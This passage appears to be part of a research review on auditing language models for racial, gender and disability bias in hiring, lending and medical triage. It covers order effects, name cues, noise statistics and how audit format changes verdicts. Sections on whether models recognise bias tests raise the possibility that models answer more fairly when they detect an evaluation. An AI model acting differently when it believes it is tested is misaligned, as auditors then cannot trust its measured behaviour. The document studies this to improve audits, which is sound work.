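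The effect of order can also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad for the candidate. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), Rozado asked 20 models to choose between two people for various outcomes. When the outcome was good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models chose the person presented first 57.2% of the time. When it was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, the effect of order was much weaker or absent. An audit of a promotion tool is therefore poor evidence about a tool for choosing whom to lay off.

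### What else a name suggests

A distinctively Black name may also suggest a poorer family, so Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers were reacting to class. They found little relationship between how often a name got callbacks and how educated the mothers of children with that name tended to be. Kline and colleagues found no clear differences between individual names of the same race and sex. Both results suggest that employers responded mainly to race.

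Names can distort a test for racial bias because they may suggest more than race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten people and four language models what the names in their audit suggested. Both people and models identified the intended race for every name, but their impressions of social class closely followed race. Two of the models also rated people with Hispanic names as foreign-born 70% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 10% for Black and white names. If a tool gave Hispanic names lower scores, the cause might therefore be bias against immigrants.

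A name swap measures a model's response to everything a name suggests, not only to race. This matters to an auditor who reports the result as racial bias or has to find its cause, though it may not matter to the applicant, who loses the interview either way. A distinctive name is also only one possible cue to race. Many Black applicants don't have one, and a model might react to dialect or to the neighbourhood in an address.

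Résumés can also differ by accident. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, found an apparent preference for more experienced candidates, but most of it came from how the résumés were put together.

### Noise that looks like bias

A model may score the same résumé 78 on one run and 83 on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but lowering it to zero doesn't always remove it. When Morla and colleagues sent an open model three identical requests at temperature zero, they got two different decisions. Auditors therefore need to know how much the answers vary when the name stays the same.

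AgentFairBench is a set of invented applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. Each application appears under names from six groups (white, Black and Hispanic men and women). In an early draft, the researchers subtracted the lowest of the six scores from the highest and compared this range with the difference between two runs of an identical application. The range was about 2.4 times as large, and they read this as substantial bias.

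They later realised that six numbers spread more widely than two even if only chance is involved. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the averages are:

difference between two runs = 1.128 σ

range of six runs = 2.534 σ

If a model's scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, two identical runs will differ by about 4.5 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six will differ by about 10.1. A test that compares six groups with two runs would therefore make an unbiased model seem to vary about 2.25 times as much between groups as between runs. This effect accounts for nearly all of the 2.4 ratio in the early draft.

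The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model answers yes at random 10% of the time, two answers will differ in 18% of cases, and six answers will include at least one disagreement in 47%.

The corrected method compares the range across six groups with the range across six identical runs. Morla and colleagues tried both methods on 40 sets of results from three Anthropic models and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The faulty method put 32 of the 40 sets above the noise level, and the corrected method put 10 there. Those ten were hard to interpret because they came from a model that gave nearly the same results on every run, which left hardly any noise to compare them with.

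A range can also miss a small bias that is always in the same direction. To look for one, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each application many times and checked whether the real labels gave larger differences between the groups' averages than the shuffled ones. The real labels gave larger differences in 4 of 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each. The highest and lowest groups were only 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale.

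Even so, the impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate) was 0.77 in one of the four, which fails the four-fifths rule. The researchers caution against reading much into this because it is based on only 24 invented candidates.

### Changing the format of the question

Audits have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Huy Nghiem and colleagues as an example. The models they tested favored women when choosing from a set of candidates, but offered women lower salaries when considering candidates one at a time. The tasks differed both in the type of decision and in whether candidates were considered together, so the study can't show which difference reversed the result.

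Lukk varied the format in which fourteen models judged 600 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. The appeals were written to resemble real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. The models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them. They favoured minority claimants in the ratings but penalised some groups in the rankings. The differences were small. Black claimants gained 0.09 of a point in the ratings, and Asian claimants lost 0.067 of a place in the rankings.

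The models mostly divided the money equally when the appeals differed only in the claimants' names. Lukk also ran a disguised version of the test, in which each claimant had a different story and the names rotated among the stories from one prompt to the next. In that version, the racial gap grew from $36 to $121.

The models may have recognised the obvious version as a bias test and behaved better than usual, in which case the simplest audits would make models look less biased than they are. A more innocent explanation is that a sensible judge gives identical appeals identical amounts whether or not anyone is testing for bias.

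### A larger test of hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions with more legal consequences. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, three closed (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two with open weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). They took 12 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients from AgentFairBench and gave each one 40 different names. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applicants, with ties allowed.

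The ranking prompts came in four types:

| | Names from four races | Names from one group |
|---|---|---|
| Same application four times | Obvious bias test | Only a hobby or neighbourhood differs |
| Four applications of different quality | Disguised bias test | Placebo, with no racial difference to find |

In the disguised tests, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list.

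Vohra and Ravikiran chose 36 comparisons in advance. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's, for each of the three kinds of decision and three formats. With 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two false alarms, so they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after the correction. In hiring, for example, the models shortlisted Black-named applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white-named ones, a difference within the margin of error.

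A result like this means little if the test could not have detected a bias, so the researchers added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They measured disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but these estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method clearly detects large biases, but the ones that Lukk reported are small.

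To deal with small biases, Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether their data could rule out effects as large as Lukk's. They needed more data for the hiring rankings, so they added 12,000 ranked applications after seeing the first results.

| | Rating advantage of 0.090 points | Ranking penalty of 0.067 places |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Lending | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
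| Triage | Ruled out | Not ruled out |

Smaller effects remain possible everywhere. In the lending ratings, Black-named applicants scored 0.045 points higher than white-named ones, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. That difference would be significant in a single test, but it was not significant after correction for 36 comparisons. The hiring rankings have a further gap, because the limit Vohra and Ravikiran calculated there is for Black-named applicants, while the penalty Lukk found fell on Asian claimants.

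The result also covers only names, 36 invented applicants and rankings that allow ties, so a tool that forces a strict order might still show the reversal. When the researchers ran Lukk's original appeals through the same five models, the differences went in the same directions as before but were too uncertain to confirm. It is therefore unclear whether the reversal depends on charity, on something about Lukk's appeals or on forcing a strict order.

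### Whether models recognise the test

In the obvious bias tests, the models ranked all four applicants equally every time. When Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models the same prompts and asked what each was for, the models described 89% of the prompts as tests of fairness or bias. The models may have recognized the tests and hidden their preferences, but these results don't establish that they did.

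However, when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models also ranked them equally every time and called the prompts bias tests just as often. The models may have tied the applicants only because the applications were otherwise identical, not because they recognised a test. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every prompt with matching applications also looked like a test. Either way, matching applications shown side by side reveal little about a model's preferences.

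The way an auditor asks models whether they recognize a test also affects the answer. In a multiple-choice version that listed "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised tests and 74% of the placebos, which had no racial difference. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised tests and 5% of the placebos that way, so the option itself seems to have suggested the idea.

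The order of the list mattered again. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect for any demographic group was 0.049 standard deviations. Position mattered about as much as race or sex, but the uncertainty is too great to say it mattered more. This finding is weaker than the paper's claim that audit verdicts reflect how the audit is constructed more than they reflect demographic bias.

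Vohra and Ravikiran also caught themselves making the kind of mistake they warned about. Their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original hiring prompt, against 3.39 for those with white names. As a result, Black-named applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points when the prompt was reworded. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

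### What a defensible audit includes

An auditor should test the tool as the employer will use it, with the same model, prompt and type of decision. If recruiters will see a ranked list, the auditor needs to test rankings, even if individual scores show no bias. Before collecting any data, the auditor should record the main comparison and the size of gap that would count as a problem.

The auditor should submit every application under several names from every group, and in every position if the tool compares candidates. The auditor should also check what the model associates with the names, and whether one group has weaker applications in any subset of the data. Disguised comparisons and placebos are worth including when a tool evaluates several candidates at once.

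Auditors need to repeat each request to tell bias from noise. Morla and colleagues recommend at least 36 applications with three runs each. They calculate that this gives a 97% chance of detecting a shift against one group when the shift is half the standard deviation of the noise. Testing is fairly cheap, as they paid about $2.20 for 1,080 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5.

An audit report should state the smallest gap the audit could have detected, and auditors should check that figure by planting disparities of about that size and seeing whether the audit finds them. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, the gap among human employers was 2.1 percentage points. An audit that can detect only gaps of 10 points or more could miss a tool several times as biased as those employers.

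The auditor also has to show that the tool can tell strong candidates from weak ones, as *Minimal But Conditional* did, because a tool that picked people at random would pass every name-swap test. Finally, the employer needs selection rates for its real applicants, since even a perfect name-swap audit would miss a penalty for career breaks.

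## Which groups do current models favour or penalise?

Two large hiring audits from 2026 found that most current language models slightly favour women over men, and either favour Black applicants or treat them the same as white applicants. One audit also covered disability and found that disabled applicants did worse on average, though not with every model. The best-known results from 2024 were quite different.

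### Results up to 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested the stage at which an employer searches a database for candidates. They used three embedding models, which turn a document into a list of numbers rather than generating text. The software compares these lists to retrieve the résumés most similar to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan put 120 first names, all with the surname Williams, on 554 résumés and recorded whose résumés ranked in the top 10% for 571 job descriptions.

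White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names fared worst, losing to white men's names in all 27 comparisons of the two.

These results depended heavily on how common the names were. The white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of online text, roughly in line with the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been reacting to the rarity of the names more than to race. An applicant called Latisha would be disadvantaged in both cases, because distinctively Black names are rarer. But the 85.1% figure is weak evidence that these models favour white people as such,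 and it is a poor guide to chatbots, which work differently.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew the work history, education and skills at random, so the groups were equally qualified on average. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. An auditor who compared applicants only by race would have found a gap of 0.07 points, because Black women's high scores mostly offset Black men's low ones.

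GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a shift of a third of a point in the average means that a few people moved a full five-point step. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, and Black women's 1.7 points higher.

The team later tested four more models and reported in a VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), that all five favoured women. They are less clear about Black men, writing first that most of the models marked them down and then that all five did. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) had already found significant bias against men in at least one industry in seven of ten models, most of all in healthcare.

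### Dialect instead of names

Names and stated race are obvious cues, and developers train models to be careful with them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used a subtler cue. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, together with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" for "I be". The researchers then measured how probable a model found various words as the end of a sentence about the writer:

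P(word | "a person who says [tweet] tends to be")

Comparing a model's responses to the two versions of a tweet shows which words the model associates with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found similar results with tweets that were not translations of each other. They also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, to check whether the models were biased against all nonstandard text, and concluded that such a bias could not explain the results.

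The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with jobs such as cook and guard. They associated standard English with jobs such as professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English. No court would decide a case this way, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that dialect alone changed the models' decisions.

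Post-training seemed to hide bias against African Americans rather than remove it. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. They rated the words each model chose from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt used African American English without mentioning race, the average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in more than human feedback.

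Dialect is more likely to appear in the transcript of a spoken interview than in a polished résumé. A name-swap audit would miss dialect bias because it doesn't change the applicant's own words. It isn't clear whether current models still have this bias. The newest model that Hofmann and colleagues tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and neither of the large 2026 audits varied dialect.

### Fourteen models on the same test

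Most audits before 2026 covered a few models each and used different methods, so nobody could tell whether changes in the results came from the models or the methods. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave the same test to fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. The test was based on Kline and colleagues' experiment with human employers and used some of the same names.

The study used four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. The model evaluated one candidate at a time, answering "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. A second test compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

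The table shows which group got more interviews and by how many percentage points. "None" means the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, and an asterisk marks gaps that are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

| Model | Released | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | White +2.12 | Men +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | None | Women +5.80 |
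| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | Black +0.61 | Women +1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | Black +3.01 | Women +0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | None | Women +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Black +0.37* | None |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | None | Women +0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | Black +1.04 | Women +2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | Black +0.70 | Women +0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | Black +0.40* | Not tested |
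| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | Black +1.04 | Women +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | None | None |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | Black +0.67 | Women +0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | Black +1.60 | Women +0.67 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

No model released after 2023 significantly favoured white names or men. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected, making models favour minority and female candidates, and that better methods then brought them back to neutrality. OpenAI's models are consistent with this explanation: they favoured white names in 2023, favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no gap in 2026.

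The evidence on older models comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model from 2023. Its gap of 2.12 points is close to the employers' 2.1 in Kline and colleagues' experiment, but it selected 91% of candidates for interview, while the employers contacted about a quarter. The model's interview rates were therefore roughly 92% and 90%, an impact ratio of 0.98, compared with about 0.92 for the employers. By that measure, the model was less biased than the employers.

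The evidence that newer models have smaller racial gaps is also weak. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 is the newest model in the table and has one of the larger gaps. Meta's two Llama models differ in size as well as date, and the smaller one has a much larger gap, so the difference between them may be due to size rather than date.

The correlation between models' gaps on race and on sex depends on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Gao and colleagues report that models with a larger gap on race tend to have a larger gap on sex in the same direction, as one would expect if both had a common cause in post-training. Their published figures give a correlation of 0.31 across the thirteen models given both tests, but −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has the largest gap on sex and no significant gap on race, while Llama 3.1 8B has the largest gap on race and a modest one on sex.

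Most of the gaps would be hard to notice in practice. If 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants with equal records applied, GPT-4o-mini would advance about six more Black applicants than white applicants. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men. The men's rate was 0.79 times the women's (the impact ratio), just under four-fifths.

A model can have a gap of zero even if the name affects its answers about individual candidates. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,775 of the racial pairs, or about 7%. It favoured the white name in 871 and the Black name in 904, so the differences cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random, because a model's answers can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting Gao and colleagues used.

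GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the test of race and 45% in the test of sex, although the prompt was the same and the candidates were similar. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is far larger than the effect of any name.

The test also differs from how an employer would probably use a model. It allowed a one-word answer with no explanation, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, the working-out a model can do before it answers. The model's clean result may not hold for a tool that reasons about each applicant at length.

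### Disability, and candidates who state their group

Names can't convey disability, so an auditor who wants to test for disability bias has to state it in the résumé. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, added to each résumé a short block of personal information stating the candidate's gender and race and whether they reported a disability. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been through post-training, and nine were base models.

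The model read a job's requirements and two résumés, and answered "1" or "2". The candidates differed in their qualifications as well as their groups, and each model made 70,800 such choices. The researchers then worked out how much each feature counted, with a formula that in simplified form is:

log(odds of choosing A over B) = β × (difference in group) + w × (difference in qualifications)

Here β is the effect of belonging to a group and w is the weight of a qualification. The actual analysis has a separate β for gender, race and disability, and a separate w for education, work experience, grades and skills.

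The instruction-tuned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (β = 0.119), so a woman would win about 53 of 100 contests against an equally qualified man. Black candidates won 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates won 6% less often than those who reported no disability. All twenty instruction-tuned models favoured women, and eighteen favoured Black candidates. Several of these models reason before answering, so the bias isn't confined to models that answer immediately.

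Results for disability were less consistent. Some models favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them, so the average penalty of 6% may be too high or too low for any particular tool. With pay and the size of the occupation held at their averages, the penalty was about 4% in the occupations with the smallest share of disabled workers and 9% in those with the largest. It was also larger for candidates with no work experience (11%) than for those with some (7%). Wang and colleagues compare this to human employers who rely on low expectations of a group when they know little about an applicant.

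They describe the effects as comparable to six months to a year of extra education. This comparison makes the effects sound large because the models gave education little weight. The models gave work experience much more weight, and by the same calculation, being a woman had the same effect as under three months of extra work experience, and reporting a disability had the same effect as having about six weeks less.

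Human employers have been much harsher than models on disabled applicants. Louis Lippens and colleagues' meta-analysis of correspondence audits found that disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses than others and Black applicants 32% fewer, while women got 4% more. The comparison is loose, because employers decided whether to call an applicant back, while the models had to choose between two résumés.

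### What post-training changes

Wang and colleagues compared ten matched pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the finished assistant from the same developer. The models in each pair share a basic design and, with one exception, a version, so they differ mainly in post-training. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%.

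These percentages are easy to misread because the base models chose almost at random, so they couldn't show a strong preference for anything. Post-training also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%, so the models became more sensitive to everything on the résumés, including group membership.

The last two columns express each group effect as the amount of work experience that would have the same effect on the model's choice. They use the figures that Wang and colleagues published for the ten pairs.

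| | β before | β after | In months of experience, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 | −2.6 |

By this measure, the advantages for women and Black candidates barely changed, and the disability penalty shrank. Both measures are legitimate. β shows how often group membership will decide between two finalists who are almost equally good, and post-training increased this. When candidates differ a lot, the number of months shows how much better a disabled candidate has to be to make up for the penalty, and post-training reduced that number. The claim in the paper's title is therefore true of close contests but doubtful for a typical pool of applicants.

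Wang and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for a reason why disability fared worst. Olmo 3 was the only model family in the study whose developer publishes all its training data. They used language models to sort 110,295 post-training examples about safety, and checked samples by hand. About 4.6% of the examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, with 34% fewer for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race.

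The researchers also examined the internal workings of Olmo 3, which processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. They changed one candidate's stated group, recorded how these numbers changed, and calculated how far the change pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. They then compared the finished model with its base version, from before post-training. In the final layer, post-training had pushed the model towards Black candidates (+0.44) and women (+0.27), and slightly away from disabled candidates (−0.08).

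This fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups whose equality their training examples defend. However, the evidence covers only three groups, and one of them has to come last. Race had more of the supportive examples and the larger internal shift, but women got the larger advantage in hiring, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. The final-layer measurement is also nearly the model's answer in another form, so it adds little independent support. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with many more examples about disability, and see whether that copy stops penalising disability.

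Hofmann and colleagues' results suggest a related explanation. Post-training teaches a model how to behave when the text shows that someone is Black or a woman, but it may teach less about cues that rarely appear in the training examples, such as a dialect or a disability. This would also explain why post-training reduced stereotypes in OpenAI's replayed chats but increased the effect of group membership in hiring when other things were equal.

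### Why the audits disagree

GPT-3.5 shows how much the design of an audit can matter. It favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or a no, but women when An and colleagues asked for a score out of 100. Gaebler and colleagues also found a tilt towards women. OpenAI updated the model several times, so the three teams may have used different versions. But *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies of the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find bias by pregnancy and political affiliation. If one model can favour either sex depending on the question, the reversal that Gao and colleagues found between 2023 and 2024 may partly reflect how GPT-3.5 handles one-word answers.

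Results also depend on how a candidate's race is indicated. Wang and colleagues stated it outright and found an advantage for Black candidates in nearly every model, while Vohra and Ravikiran used only names and found no significant differences in five newer models. A block that lists gender, race and disability together makes these traits prominent, and might lead a model to respond as a fair employer would be expected to. A name is a weaker signal but closer to what most screening tools receive, provided the employer keeps its diversity forms separate from the applications.

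The group a model favours can also depend on the decision it is asked to make. GPT-4o-mini gave more interviews to women in Gao and colleagues' audit, but it estimated higher salaries for men in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a November 2026 study by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues. Forcing a model to choose between candidates also enlarges small preferences, as in Rozado's paired test.

Most audits compare groups only with each other, so they can't show whether a model is generous to one group or harsh on the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used a nameless copy of each résumé as a baseline. For a weak candidate for a fraud-related job, one Gemini model rated every named version lower than the baseline, whether the name suggested a man, a woman or any of three racial groups. For a strong candidate in human resources, a Claude model rated both men and women higher. In cases like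 these, adding a name can affect the rating more than changing one name to another.

The best-supported hiring result is that models favour women. This appears in scores, yes-or-no answers and forced choices, whether gender is stated or signalled by a name, and in models from many developers. The advantage is usually small, and salary estimates favour men instead. There is less support for an advantage for Black candidates. It appears in both large audits of 2026 and in Gaebler and colleagues' older audit. Keita and colleagues also report that Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates when they added realistic context. But many individual models show no racial gap when given only a name.

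The evidence that models penalise Black men comes mainly from An and colleagues' study and from Wilson and Caliskan's tests, which used names that differed in frequency. Wang and colleagues tested whether being both Black and male changed the result and found no significant effect. Gao and colleagues' published racial gaps combine men and women, so a bonus for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men.

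Two kinds of test provide evidence for the disability penalty. Wang and colleagues tested stated disabilities, while Wilson and Caliskan cite a study by Kate Glazko and colleagues in which ChatGPT ranked a résumé first only 25% of the time when the résumé mentioned a disability-related award. An award should help a candidate, so this suggests that mentioning disability did some harm. The average penalty is plausible, but its size for any current model is uncertain.

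### Emergency medicine

In medicine it is often unclear which treatment counts as favourable. In an audit published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases. They presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' own institution, the models recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. They recommended no further testing more often for low-income patients.

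*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. These extra recommendations can make care worse. An unnecessary procedure carries risks, and a man who comes in with chest pain has received worse care if he leaves with a psychiatric referral because the notes mention that he is gay.

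Newer models didn't necessarily do better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, using the same 32 labels and an unlabelled version for comparison. Its decisions varied with the labels as much as GPT-4o's had, and on several measures it seemed worse. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, saw improvement across OpenAI's models in hiring.

The labels may explain part of the contrast, since Vohra and Ravikiran's triage test varied only names and found no significant differences. Doctors' notes do sometimes record that a patient is homeless or gay, so a test with labels is realistic for these groups. The information is medically relevant to some complaints, but its influence is harder to justify when it changes who gets a scan.

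Bias in medicine also differs between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. Qwen, one of the three, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women as needing less pain medication. A hospital that checked only one of these decisions could easily miss the bias in the other.

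### Groups that the hiring audits leave out

Income and insurance status affected model outputs in the medical audits, but the hiring audits rarely test for class except through what a name might suggest. Gao and colleagues compared two races and two sexes. Wang and colleagues added disability as a single yes or no, which puts a wheelchair user and someone with schizophrenia in the same category. Keita and colleagues note that studies of language models seldom include Arab applicants or people from largely Muslim countries, though experiments have shown that human employers discriminate against both.

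Neither of the large 2026 audits varied age or religion. Gao and colleagues held age constant within each pair. In Lippens and colleagues' meta-analysis, human employers discriminated against older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Age is also harder to hide than most characteristics, because a model can estimate it from a graduation year or the date of a first job.

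## Do biased descriptions lead to biased decisions?

A language model can describe a group in stereotyped terms without making biased decisions about its members, and the reverse is also possible. GPT-5.2 rated women as much more emotional than men in the HEXACO audit, but GPT-5.4-mini, a later model from the same developer, invited men and women to interview at about the same rate. A tool that marks down career breaks can reject more women even if it produces no text about them.

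Those examples involve different models, so they can't show whether stereotypes affect decisions. Researchers have to measure both in the same model to find out. Some have checked whether the models with the strongest stereotypes also make the most uneven decisions. Others have changed a stereotype, or the wording of an application, and looked for a change in the decisions. This method gives better evidence of cause and effect.

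### Early evidence from word embeddings

For years, researchers tried to remove stereotypes from word embeddings, assuming this would make the software built on them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had confirmed this assumption, so they tested it. They trained embeddings, scored them with the word association test that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced, and built them into working software.

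One program worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a biased program may pick the nurse. Other programs detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers then increased or reduced the stereotypes in the embeddings, for example reducing them by moving "she" and "housekeeper" further apart, and repeated the measurements.

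In most conditions, the researchers found no correlation, or a negative one, between stereotypes in the embeddings and the programs' errors. They found a positive correlation, which would be expected if the stereotypes caused the errors, in only a few conditions.

Part of the problem was that the two tests often measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis but scored the embeddings on words from the programs' own tests. It found a moderate to high correlation for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech. The choice of test sentences also affected the results in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022). An earlier study had found a strong correlation using the same sentences for both measurements. When the researchers measured the stereotype on different sentences, that measurement explained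 only 2.5% of the variation in the software's bias.

Chatbots work differently from this older software, but the mismatch is just as likely with them. An auditor who finds that a model associates women with anxiety may learn little about its decisions that don't depend on anxiety.

### Average scores and actual selections

Even when scores determine who is selected, groups with similar average scores can be selected at different rates. Cyberey and colleagues showed this in simulations and also measured how often it happens. They had ten open models judge how well candidates fitted four real job adverts. Each pool held one candidate from each of eight groups (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic men and women), and the highest-scoring candidates were selected.

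The gap in average scores between white men and each other group had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap in selection rates, too weak to distinguish from zero. An auditor who used average scores to find the fairest of the ten models would often have chosen a more biased one.

A measure that uses ranks did much better, with a correlation of 0.86. It compares every candidate from group A with every candidate from group B:

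r = (share of pairs in which A's candidate ranks higher) − (share in which B's candidate ranks higher)

The models also graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries. The average gap worked well on this task, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the rank measure. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this is because the essay scores spread fairly evenly around the middle. The résumé scores bunched near the top, with some far below, and extreme scores can change a group's average a lot without affecting who is selected.

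Suppose group A's candidates score 95, 50 and 50, and group B's score 65, 65 and 65. Both groups average 65, so an auditor who compares averages finds no bias. But if there is only one place and it goes to the highest scorer, a candidate from group A gets it.

The rank measure doesn't solve this. Of the nine possible pairs, A's candidate wins three (95 against each 65) and loses six:

r = 3/9 − 6/9 = −0.33

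The negative sign suggests that the scores favour B, although A takes the only place. Whether that is right depends on how many places there are:

| Places | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

The rank measure suggests that B does better, which is true with three or four places but the reverse of what happens with one. The correlation of 0.86 means that the measure worked well for those models and pools, but an auditor still has to apply the employer's actual selection rule.

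Whether a ranking counts as biased can also depend on the measure. In an example audit in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System*, the software passed every check on scores, on who stayed in the top ten and on selection rates, and only measures of how the order changed raised concerns. The order probably doesn't matter if a recruiter interviews all ten people, but it does if the recruiter starts at the top and stops after finding three good candidates.

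### Word associations and choices in chatbots

The best-known evidence that chatbots' stereotypes affect their decisions comes from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study started with GPT-4, which looked almost unbiased on standard tests. For instance, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98% of the time when a BBQ question lacked the information needed to answer it.

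They then gave eight models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or groups next to each. With the names Julia and Ben and a mix of words about weddings and offices, the score is:

bias = (share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1

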